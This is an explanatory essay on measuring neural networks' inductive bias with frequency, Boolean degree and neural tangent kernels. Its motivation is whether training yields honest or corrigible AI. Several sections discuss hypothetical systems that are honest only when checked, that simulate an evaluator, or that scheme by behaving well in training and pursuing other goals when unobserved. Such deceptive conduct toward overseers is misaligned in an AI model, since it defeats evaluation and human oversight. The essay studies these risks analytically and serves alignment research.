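# Measuring neural networks' inductive bias toward high-level concepts such as values, deception and corrigibility

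## Why training data does not settle what a network learns

Inductive bias is the tendency of a learning process to arrive at some generalisations rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Every learning system has one, including neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs on a set of examples come close to the outputs its developers want. The network also produces outputs for inputs outside that set, and the examples alone do not determine what those outputs will be.

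Mathematicians can describe part of this bias precisely, for properties such as how quickly a function's output varies with its input. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would like to describe just as precisely whether training tends to produce honest systems or deceptive ones. They would also like to know whether it favours corrigibility, a system's willingness to let its operators correct, retrain or shut it down. It is far from clear that any existing measure of inductive bias can answer these questions.

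A small example shows why every learner needs a bias. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it will taste good. If we simplify the problem so that each mango is brown or green, soft or hard, and large or small, there are eight kinds of mango and 2^8 = 256 possible rules for calling each kind good or bad. Each kind the shopper tastes eliminates half of the remaining rules, so after five kinds, eight rules are left, and all eight fit the data perfectly. For any kind the shopper has not tasted, four of these rules predict "good" and four predict "bad". To make a prediction anyway, the shopper must rely on something besides the tastings, perhaps an assumption that similar mangoes taste alike.

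The eight surviving rules are candidate generalisations, meaning rules that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. A learner can choose among candidates by excluding some from the start. For example, a learner that can only draw a straight line across the square of colour and softness will never pick out just the mangoes in the middle. A learner can also keep many rules available and prefer some of them. Modern networks depend heavily on preference, because they have enough weights to fit their training data perfectly in many different ways. Classical generalisation theorems work by limiting the class of available rules, and their guarantees become vacuous for classes this large, yet the networks still generalise well.

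Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the popular explanation that training favours simple rules. They argue that no theorem connects the newer notions of simplicity, which describe a single model rather than a class of models, to good generalisation, so the explanation relies on an argument that nobody has supplied. Their objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to goals than to mangoes, because people disagree much more about which of two goals is simpler.

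### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform video game, as a test of generalisation. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives reward.

In this layout, if the coin always sits at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of the two goals an agent would learn. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions and not from labelled answers. The agents took the screen's pixels as input and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.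 Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the end. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot.

The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did this across training runs with different random seeds.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* at the same scale and reported exact rates. On 50,000 levels with the coin moved, their agent collected it 59.13% of the time. A baseline program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava plausibly accounts for the difference. Langosco and colleagues instead used as their baseline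 the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin, and their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline implies. The original agents may therefore have kept a weak tendency to go towards the coin.

Instead of learning to go right, the agents might have learned to head for the wall that closes each level. To separate these two explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The training method has a second component, a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic had learned something different, because its estimates were highest near the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible.

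This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. On new inputs, the system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops doing anything sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. The paper defines goals purely by behaviour, so the term does not imply that a network represents a goal internally or wants to reach it.

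In CoinRun, agents went for the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. This is decent evidence against the view that a network will learn some arbitrary rule just because many such rules fit the data. But the researchers knew which ambiguity to remove, and in other environments this took more varied training data. They also trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, then varied its position within a region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

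A network can learn the wrong goal even when the intended one would earn slightly more reward in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, which earned reward, and to avoid monsters. It could pick up shields for protection against the monsters, but these earned no reward. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes. In longer test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general pattern: if situations that separate the two goals are rare in training, a policy that pursues the wrong one still earns close to the maximum average reward. A strong bias can then outweigh the small difference in reward. The amount of contrary data needed to change the outcome could serve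 as a crude measure of the bias's strength, but only for goals that someone has already thought to separate.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate how little information was missing. Their method used the training data and unrewarded play in the new levels to produce two hypotheses about the reward, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A human then picked the right one, adding a single bit of information that no number of levels with the coin at the end would have supplied. After further training on that choice, the agent collected the coin 71.70% of the time. The method is proprietary and the numbers come from its developers, so I would not rely on the size of the gain.

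### Where the bias comes from

A network's architecture, the layout of its layers and connections, determines which functions its weights can express. The CoinRun agents worked from the current frame alone, with no memory of earlier ones, so they could not have learned a rule such as "go back for a coin that has left the screen", whatever the rewards.

The training procedure then selects among the functions that the architecture allows. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on a small batch of examples. It may reach only some of the functions that the network could express. The random initial weights and the quantity that training optimises also affect which function the network learns. In CoinRun, the critic and the part of the network that chose actions shared image-processing layers and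 learned from the same play, yet they learned different proxies for the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two parts have different inductive biases.

Pre-training adds a third source. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) models future systems on a method already common for language models, in which developers first train a network on a very large body of data, then fine-tune it with rewards based on human feedback. Fine-tuning therefore starts from weights that already encode a great deal about the world, and those weights affect how the network generalizes from the fine-tuning data.

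An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten worked examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an arithmetic expression. The weights did not change, so the way Gopher extended the pattern had to come from the model as it already was. It correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask for the value of 6 first, even though the prompt told it to give the result once all values were known. The ten examples fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer".

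These sources of inductive bias are hard to separate in a language model, because the pre-trained weights are the product of an architecture and a training procedure. A measure that covers only the architecture may therefore be of little use for predicting what fine-tuning will do.

### Concepts that people describe by meaning

"Go right" is easy to state in terms of positions on a screen. Honesty is a high-level concept: people describe it by its meaning, and nobody has a formula for it over raw inputs such as pixels or words. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, do give an exact definition. Let Y be the thing a question asks about. The answer y is honest if, for every alternative answer ŷ,

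P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the system observes),

where P is the probability according to the system's own model of the world. An honest answer is the system's best guess. A truthful answer is one that is in fact correct, which is a separate matter, since a system with a poor model can be honest and wrong.

The main input to this formula is what the system believes, which the text of a question and answer does not contain. In reply to the same question, "The sun is shining" may be honest from one system and dishonest from another. Corrigibility has a similar problem because it depends on who the system's operators are, what counts as a correction, and what the system would do if an operator tried to shut it down.

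Researchers can test whether a function changes slowly with its input by computing it on two nearby inputs and measuring how far apart the outputs are. They don't need to know what the inputs mean. Networks tend to learn slowly varying functions before quickly varying ones, a tendency called spectral bias, and theorists can work with it because the property is easy to define.

The candidate generalisations "be honest" and "be honest when checked" are a good test case for any measure of inductive bias. A system following either rule gives its best guess whenever somebody can check the answer. When nobody can, a system following "be honest" still gives its best guess, but one following "be honest when checked" gives whatever answer would be best received. Developers can only reward answers that somebody can evaluate, so if their evaluations are correct, both rules earn the maximum reward on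 every training example.

Friedl and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's labels, all of them right. The agent may learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ when code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find. Ngo and colleagues describe a more calculating system, which behaves as intended except when it predicts that nobody will notice. "Be honest when checked" covers both cases, and it does not require scheming, i.e. good behaviour in training as a means to pursue a different goal later.

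Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem about such cases. Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. Then the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. (If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, things are worse: every agent that performs optimally is then a simulator.)

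The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between rules that score equally well. Real training favours some of these rules over others, and this tendency is called inductive bias. The theorem shows that perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not give the probability that a network will be honest. A network's bias could strongly favour or disfavour honesty without contradicting the proof.

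### Four questions for any measure

To be useful here, a measure of inductive bias would have to provide some information about that preference. Four questions help assess how close a given measure comes to doing so.

1. What must somebody specify beforehand? A measure might need only the architecture, or it might need a dataset, a notion of distance between inputs, or labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers. If it needs a list of the candidate generalisations, it cannot warn anyone about a candidate that is missing from the list.

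2. Can anyone compute it before training? A quantity that requires the finished network may be useful for diagnosis. It comes too late to forecast what that network will learn, although measurements on a smaller or earlier model might still help.

3. Does it rank functions or concepts? A function assigns an output to every possible input. Many different functions count as honest, because two honest systems with different beliefs will give different answers. To get from a ranking of functions to a claim about honesty, somebody has to establish which functions are the honest ones.

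4. Has it predicted results that nobody used to build it? Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, and in CoinRun "go right" does appear to have been easier. But the main evidence that it was easier is that the agents learned it. Shah and colleagues concede that thinking in terms of goal misgeneralisation does not predict in advance which goal training will produce. Another of the maze experiments shows the difficulty. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour won over shape. Had it gone for the red line, one could have said just as readily that shape was the easier feature.

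## Frequency as a measure of what is easy to learn

Frequency gives "easier to learn" a definition that anyone can apply before training starts. The wave sin(2πkz) completes k cycles as z goes from 0 to 1, so its frequency is k. Fourier analysis expresses almost any function of one variable between 0 and 1 as a sum of such waves, each with its own amplitude (height) and phase (starting point). A function that changes slowly has most of its amplitude at low frequencies, while one that changes rapidly also needs high frequencies.

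### Slow waves come first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, built target functions by adding ten waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum from 200 equally spaced points, and every 100 steps they computed how much of each wave the network had learned. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when they made the fastest wave ten times as tall as the slowest, so that the fast waves accounted for most of the initial error.

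Part of the explanation is mathematical. The network used ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and otherwise output zero. For a function of one variable, the amplitude of such a network at frequency k falls off like 1/k², and the effect of a small weight change on that amplitude falls off at least as fast as 1/k. Doubling the frequency therefore halves the upper bound on how quickly gradient descent can correct an error at that frequency. The bound also depends on the size of the weights, which grow only gradually during training.

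In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks a fixed distance in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the learned function deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency parts. They conclude that a network needs finely tuned weights to express high frequencies, and that such weights occupy a small volume of the space of possible weights.

The effect also appears on real data. The researchers took images of handwritten digits from two classes and added a wave to the correct labels as noise. Slow noise damaged the network's performance on clean labels. With fast noise, the network learned the true labels first and fitted the noise later, so stopping early would have given a network that ignored errors in its own training data. (They got the same pattern with a kernel's eigenfunctions, which resemble waves of increasing frequency, in place of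 ordinary waves.)

These experiments mostly concern the order in which a network learns things, which is not quite the same as a preference between candidate generalisations. With enough training, the network may still fit a fast wave that is present in the training data. Spectral bias affects the final result where the data leave a gap, or when training stops early.

Frequency also depends on how the inputs are laid out. Rahaman and colleagues bent the line from 0 to 1 into a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with up to 20 petals. The target was the same function of position along the curve each time, but the network received only each point's two coordinates in the plane. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can rise and fall many times along a winding curve. The same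 labels can therefore be hard or easy to learn, depending on the coordinates the network receives.

In the flower experiments, two networks that differed only in their random initial weights both classified the points on a 20-petal flower almost perfectly, but they disagreed over much of the rest of the plane. This is a reason to doubt that spectral bias will pick out a single generalisation.

### Frequency in image classifiers

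A full Fourier transform requires the function's values on a dense grid of inputs. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. A grid with only ten points per number would require 10^3072 evaluations.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used two substitutes in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. One extends the label-noise test to many classes. They moved some probability from the correct label to the others, by an amount that varied as a wave across the space of images, and measured how readily a network learned the wave. Networks learned sufficiently low-frequency waves almost immediately, but did not learn the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the training data.

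The other substitute works on a finished network without retraining it. The researchers faded one validation image into another, typically in 50 to 100 steps, and recorded the network's class probabilities at each step. This record is one-dimensional, so its Fourier transform takes little compute. During training, the frequency fell on paths between images of the same class and rose on paths between classes. The gap between the two was larger in more accurate models.

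So a good classifier seems to be nearly flat within a class and to change abruptly at the boundary. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the overall frequency of the learned function, which is a problem for equating low frequency with good generalisation. One limitation of the method is that an image halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure, so the measurements partly reflect behaviour on images the network would not be shown in practice.

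Another problem with measuring how much the output changes along a path is that a simple function with large outputs can score the same as a complex one, as Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point out in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They studied CLIP models, which match images with text. Their method splits each image into coarse, medium and fine detail, fades one band at a time, and divides the model's sensitivity to coarse detail by its sensitivity to fine detail. When they made the units of one CLIP model respond more smoothly and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older kind of path measure barely changed.

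A stronger preference for coarse detail had mixed effects. At one intermediate setting, the model's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two variants with new images rose from 90.74% to 92.05%, but its accuracy under an attack that makes small, misleading changes to the pixels fell from 41.21% to 26.59%.

However, Chang and colleagues' ratio measures frequency within an image, whereas spectral bias is about the frequency of the function that maps images to labels. A classifier that switches its answer back and forth as an image gets brighter uses only the coarsest information in the image, but its function has a high frequency. The ratio is therefore good evidence about which frequencies in an image a model uses, but only indirect evidence about how simple its learned function is.

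### Functions of bits

Many rules depend on yes-or-no facts instead of continuous quantities. There is a version of frequency for these too. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, products of bits such as x1x3 take the place of waves. Every function f of n bits has exactly one expansion of the form

f(x) = Σ_T f̂(T) · ∏_{i∈T} x_i,

where T runs over all subsets of the bits. This is the Fourier-Walsh expansion. The coefficient f̂(T) is the average, over all 2^n inputs, of f(x) times the product of the bits in T. The degree of a term is the number of bits in it, and the degree of a function is that of its highest term with a nonzero coefficient. A high-degree term behaves like a fast wave, because flipping any one of its many bits reverses its sign.

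Take the majority of three bits, the function that outputs whichever value occurs at least twice. The bit x1 agrees with the majority on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so its coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. The same goes for x2 and x3. Working out the remaining coefficients gives

majority = ½(x1 + x2 + x3) − ½x1x2x3.

A term's weight is the square of its coefficient, and for a function with outputs of ±1 the weights add up to 1. Here each of the four terms has weight ¼, so three quarters of the weight is at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3.

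The parity of n bits is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. It equals the product x1x2…xn, so all of its weight is at degree n. Someone who knows every bit but one still has no information about the answer.

A related measure, sensitivity, counts how many single-bit flips would change the output on a given input. For parity, it is n on every input. For the majority of three, it is 0 on the two inputs where all bits agree and 2 on the other six, an average of 1.5. Multiplying each degree by its weight and adding the results gives the same number, ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. Average sensitivity equals this sum for every function with outputs of ±1. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness.

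Parity has a very short program that works for any number of bits: start with +1, reverse the sign at every −1, and output the result. But Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* that a standard network failed to learn the parity of 30 bits even from 100,000 examples. The same network learned it when they began with inputs containing few −1s and added the others in stages. The network could therefore represent parity, but ordinary training did not find that solution.

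A function with a long description can also be easy to learn. A weighted sum of a thousand bits with arbitrary weights takes a long time to write down, but it has degree 1, and linear functions are among the easiest for a network to learn. Program length is not the same as ease of learning, so an argument that networks will readily learn some goal because it takes few words to state needs further support.

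### Networks with random weights

Gradient descent is not the only source of the preference for low frequencies. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights. It evaluated each network on a grid of points and measured the complexity of the resulting function in three ways: its average frequency, the same quantity with polynomials in place of waves, and the size of the dictionary that a standard compression algorithm builds from the list of outputs.

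Nearly all ReLU networks computed functions of low complexity, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with other units, such as sine waves or the S-shaped tanh function, computed much more complex functions as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. The number of units per layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless even though gradient descent could train it.

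The three measures correlated closely, but this can be reconciled with the parity example. The algorithm detects repeated stretches in the outputs and can miss a short program that generates those outputs. Also, measures that agree on typical random networks can disagree about a particular function.

This work is useful for prediction because the complexity of random networks correlates with what trained networks learn. On three versions of a task about remainders of sums, ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly but generalised only on the lowest-frequency version. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after the researchers tuned a factor that multiplies the input to each unit.

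In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and either was enough to predict the training label. Networks with a small factor relied mostly on the colour, while an intermediate factor gave the best accuracy on the digit. Changing this one number in the architecture thus shifted networks between two candidate generalisations, and anyone can measure its effect on complexity before training. Complexity did not fully explain the results, however, because networks with some kinds of unit failed on the remainder task at every setting.

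Most of these networks were small, but Teney and colleagues also generated text from an untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that its sequences were relatively compressible. Changing the units had a similar effect to the one in the small networks. This supports the idea that architecture contributes to bias in language models too, although the experiment did not measure the bias of pre-trained weights.

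### Transformers and sensitivity

Much of the evidence for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, concerns sensitivity, which is how readily a function's output changes when one input bit flips. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many inputs on which no single flip changes the output, once the inputs are long enough. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes its output. The weights that compute parity on long inputs therefore occupy zero volume, even though transformers can represent parity.

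Low-sensitivity functions are too rare for their number alone to explain this. If we choose a function by tossing a coin for every input, the chance that it has even one input of sensitivity zero is only about 63%. Majority has many such inputs, because changing one vote changes the result only when the count is close. In experiments at moderate input lengths, transformers reliably learned majority but failed to learn parity.

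The experiments are better evidence of a practical bias than the theorem is. The theorem also rules out the function that returns the first bit, which has a sensitivity of 1 on every input, but the transformers in the same study learned that function reliably. The proof applies only beyond some input length, which may be greater than any that occurs in practice. It also sets to zero a small constant that keeps a transformer's internal rescaling stable. Kövér and colleagues show that when this constant is positive, their transformers cannot compute any non-constant function, including majority, with a fixed margin of confidence at arbitrarily large lengths.

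Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights sharply increase the error. This agrees with what Rahaman and colleagues saw when they perturbed the weights of much simpler networks.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes a drawback of the bias when the training labels are correct but noise has flipped some of the input bits. For random functions of a few bits, the best predictor of the label from the noisy bits tends to be less sensitive than the true function. Transformers generally fail to learn the true function from such data, although they succeed for several commonly studied functions. They fail because their bias favours a simpler rule that predicts the noisy training data well.

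### Predicting answers on unseen inputs

Researchers have also used degree to predict exactly how networks will behave on inputs that training never covers. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on every possible input except one excluded group. They predicted that, of the many functions that fit this data, the networks would learn the minimum-degree interpolator. This is the unique function that fits the data with as little weight as possible on the highest-degree terms, then on the next highest, and so on down.

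Consider the majority of three bits again, and suppose that x1 and x2 are never both −1 in training. Then (1 − x1)(1 − x2) equals zero on every training input, so we can add any multiple of it without affecting the fit. Adding ½x3(1 − x1)(1 − x2) cancels the product of three bits and leaves

½(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3),

which has degree 2. On the unseen input (−1, −1, +1), the true majority is −1, but this function gives +1. The theory thus predicts the specific wrong answer as well as the failure.

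The researchers tested several such cases on a transformer with 15 input bits. In one, the target was x1x2, and the two bits were never both −1 in training. On the remaining inputs, x1x2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, which has a lower degree. The transformer learned a function very close to x1 + x2 − 1. On the excluded inputs, x1 + x2 − 1 gives −3 instead of the correct +1.

This result is impressive by the standards of the field because the prediction required only the target and the set of training inputs. Nobody had to think of x1 + x2 − 1 as a candidate beforehand. The result was also a new test of the low-degree bias that *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) had proposed based on cases in which one bit never varies during training.

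Abbe and colleagues prove the prediction for a simplified network with a very large number of random, fixed hidden units, in which training adjusts only the output weights. The proof covers targets that depend on a few of d input bits, where d is large. A typical hidden unit's squared coefficient on a product of k bits (a term of degree k) is of order 1/d^k. Building such a product from these units requires output weights whose squared size is at least of order d^k, so each additional degree multiplies this minimum by about d. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, so it replaces a high-degree term with a lower-degree one wherever the result still fits the training data.

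The bias is weaker in some other networks. An ordinary network with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the minimum-degree function and the true one, and large learning rates can increase the share of the true one. The bias also depends on the number of irrelevant bits. A transformer almost recovered the true function when the target was the parity of four bits, one of which never varied, and there were no other inputs. With slightly more irrelevant bits, it learned the low-degree alternative instead.

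The transformer in the main experiments could look at all of its input at once. Language models that generate text usually have causal attention, meaning that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested this design on the product of two bits, one of which was always +1 in training. The minimum-degree prediction is that the network ignores the constant bit and copies the other. (Some arguments that spectral bias makes scheming unlikely depend on a similar step.)

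With causal attention and no separate information about position, the prediction held for most of the eight placements of the bits tested but failed clearly for two. In the worse of these, the network learned roughly 0.45x2 + 0.55x1x2, where x1 is the constant bit. If x1 changes to −1, the output is about −0.1x2, which is close to zero. Adding position information reduced the coefficient on x1x2 from 0.55 to 0.17 for that placement, and to almost zero for the other seven.

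## Kernels as a measure of what is easy to learn

To measure a function's frequency, we first have to choose basic patterns to compare it with, such as waves for continuous inputs or products for bits. A kernel, which is a function that takes two inputs and returns a similarity score, comes with its own patterns. These are called its eigenfunctions, and other functions can be split into them. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue, which determines how quickly a learner that uses the kernel learns that pattern.

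Every neural network has a kernel of this kind, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It can be computed from the architecture and the initial weights before training.

### From weights to similarities

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output on input x, where θ is the list of all its weights and θ0 is that list at the start of training. The gradient ∇f(x) is another list of the same length. For each weight, it gives the change in the output on x per unit change in that weight, measured at θ0. As long as the weights stay close to θ0,

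f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x) · (θ − θ0).

The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is linear in the weights, though it can still depend on x in a complicated way.

Suppose that training minimises half the sum of squared errors on n examples x1, …, xn with labels y1, …, yn, and let r_j = f(x_j; θ) − y_j be the current error on example j. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η Σ_j r_j ∇f(x_j). If we put this change into the linearised network, the output on any input x changes by

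Δf(x) = −η Σ_j K(x, x_j) r_j, where K(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x').

K is the NTK. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of their gradients with respect to the weights. The value is high when the same small weight changes push both outputs in the same direction, so a step that corrects the error on one input also moves the output on the other. If the value is zero, training on one input does not change the output on the other. Since x can be any input, including one outside the training set, the formula describes generalisation as well as learning.

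The scores among the training examples form an n × n matrix, which we can also call K. If we treat training as continuous, the list of errors r obeys dr/dt = −ηKr. An eigenvector v_i of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that K only rescales, so that Kv_i = λ_i v_i, where λ_i is the eigenvalue. The amount of error along v_i therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to itself:

c_i(t) = c_i(0) · exp(−ηλ_i t).

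With η = 1, cutting this error to 1% of its initial size takes ln(100)/λ_i time units, which is about 4.6 for an eigenvalue of 1 and about 460 for an eigenvalue of 0.01.

To see where such different eigenvalues come from, suppose there are two training examples, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.99 to the other. The eigenvector (1, 1), in which both examples need the same correction, has eigenvalue 1.99, while (1, −1), in which they need opposite corrections, has eigenvalue 0.01. The network therefore learns what the two outputs have in common in about 2.3 time units but takes 460 to learn the difference between them.

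Eigenfunctions extend these patterns from the training examples to all possible inputs. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) shows that for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of waves. The network learns the low-degree, or low-frequency, harmonics faster, from fewer examples and with fewer hidden units. Spectral bias is thus one instance of a bias towards eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. On other data, the same network may have quite different eigenfunctions.

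Real image data give very uneven eigenvalues. In *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, Bowman and Montúfar (2022) computed the kernel for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and for a wide, shallow network on CIFAR-10. Both kernels had a few very large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones. A network that stops training early will have learned little beyond the few patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason early stopping reduces overfitting.

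### How long the approximation holds

The derivation assumes that the gradients stay as they were at θ0. Jacot and colleagues proved that this becomes exact for fully connected networks with smooth units as the layers become infinitely wide. Each unit then changes very little during training, but the combined effect on the output is still large. In this limit, the kernel does not depend on the particular random draw of the initial weights, only on their scale, the network's depth and the type of unit.

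Real networks have finite width and are trained on finite data. Bowman and Montúfar bound the gap between such a network's errors and the exponential decay predicted for infinite width and data, averaged over all inputs and not just the training examples. Their result requires only about as many units per layer as there are training examples, which is far more realistic than earlier requirements. But the bound grows with training time, so it mainly supports claims about early training.

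*Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) separates the sources of error in the kernel description of a shallow network whose inputs lie on a circle. With the kernel fixed at its initial value, the error from finite data shrank like 1/√n and the error from finite width like 1/√m, where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of hidden units. The description broke down only when the kernel could change during training. At least in this simple setting, then, finite size alone is a mild problem for the theory compared with changes in the kernel.

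### The lion in the snow

If the linearised network starts with an output of zero everywhere and trains until it fits all the labels, its final output on a new input x is

f(x) = K(x, X) K⁻¹ y.

Here y is the list of training labels and K(x, X) is the list of similarities between x and the training examples. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives this formula as the average prediction of infinitely wide networks over their random initial weights.

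Take a toy case with two training images, a husky in snow with the label −1 and a lion in grass with the label +1. The labels fit the rule "lion or husky", and they fit the rule "grass or snow" equally well. A lion in snow separates these two candidate generalisations. Suppose that the kernel gives the following similarities:

| | Husky in snow | Lion in grass | Lion in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
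| Lion in grass | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Lion in snow | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

For the two training images, K⁻¹y works out at (−1.11, +1.11). The prediction for the lion in snow is therefore

0.8 × (−1.11) + 0.3 × 1.11 ≈ −0.56.

The output is negative, so the network groups the lion with the husky, by background. In this symmetrical case, the sign depends only on which of the two training images the new one resembles more. The numbers are invented, and a kernel that gave the two lions a similarity of 0.9 would have led to the opposite answer. The actual similarities have to be measured for each network.

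To get this prediction, nobody had to list the candidate rules. A list does make it possible to compare them directly, by giving each rule's labels a score:

score(y) = yᵀK⁻¹y.

A lower score means the labelling suits the kernel better. On all three images, the background rule gives the labels (−1, +1, −1), which score about 2.9. The animal rule gives (−1, +1, +1), which score 10. The difference comes entirely from the lion in snow, because both rules score about 2.2 on the training images alone.

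We can also write the score in terms of eigenvectors, as Σ_i c_i²/λ_i, where c_i is now the component of the labels along eigenvector i. A labelling gets a high score if much of it lies along patterns with small eigenvalues, which the network is slow to learn. In the linearised network, the score is the squared distance from θ0 to the nearest weights that produce the labelling. Gradient descent from θ0 ends at those weights, which explains why it favours labellings with low scores.

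The score also appears in guarantees about performance on new data. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019) cites a bound by Cao and Gu on the error of wide networks that grows with √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n). With the same number of examples, quadrupling the score doubles this bound. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so two tasks with different bounds may be equally easy to learn.

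### When the score describes a prior

One could turn the scores into probabilities by using a Bayesian prior, which assigns probabilities to functions before any data arrive. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. A convenient prior is the Gaussian process, under which the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution whose covariances come from a kernel. If the mean is zero and the kernel is K, the probability density of a labelling y is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y). In the toy case, this prior would make the background labelling about 36 times as likely as the animal labelling.

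This does not mean that 36 networks would learn the background rule for every one that learned the animal rule. He et al. explain that the random initial function of an infinitely wide network follows a Gaussian process whose kernel differs from the NTK, and training then changes that function according to the NTK. The trained networks have the spread of a Bayesian posterior only if the two kernels are multiples of each other, which they are not in ordinary networks.

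There are two ways to restore the Bayesian reading, both for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. One is to train only the last layer. The appropriate kernel for the score is then the one that describes the initial function, and the earlier layers remain random. The other, which He and colleagues propose, trains every layer but adds a fixed random function to the network's output. This function supplies the missing variance, so each trained network is a random draw from the posterior whose prior has the NTK as its kernel. (If the labels are noisy, training also needs noise added to the targets and a penalty on the weights.)

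For the lion in snow, the second method would give outputs with a mean of −0.56 and a variance of 0.31, so about 16% of the trained networks would classify the animal correctly. Ordinary infinitely wide networks have the same mean but a different variance, so the 16% figure does not apply to them. Language models are even further from these conditions, since they have layers of finite width and usually train on a different loss. For them, the score can at best rank labellings, and any probabilities derived from it need separate evidence.

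### Predicting learning curves

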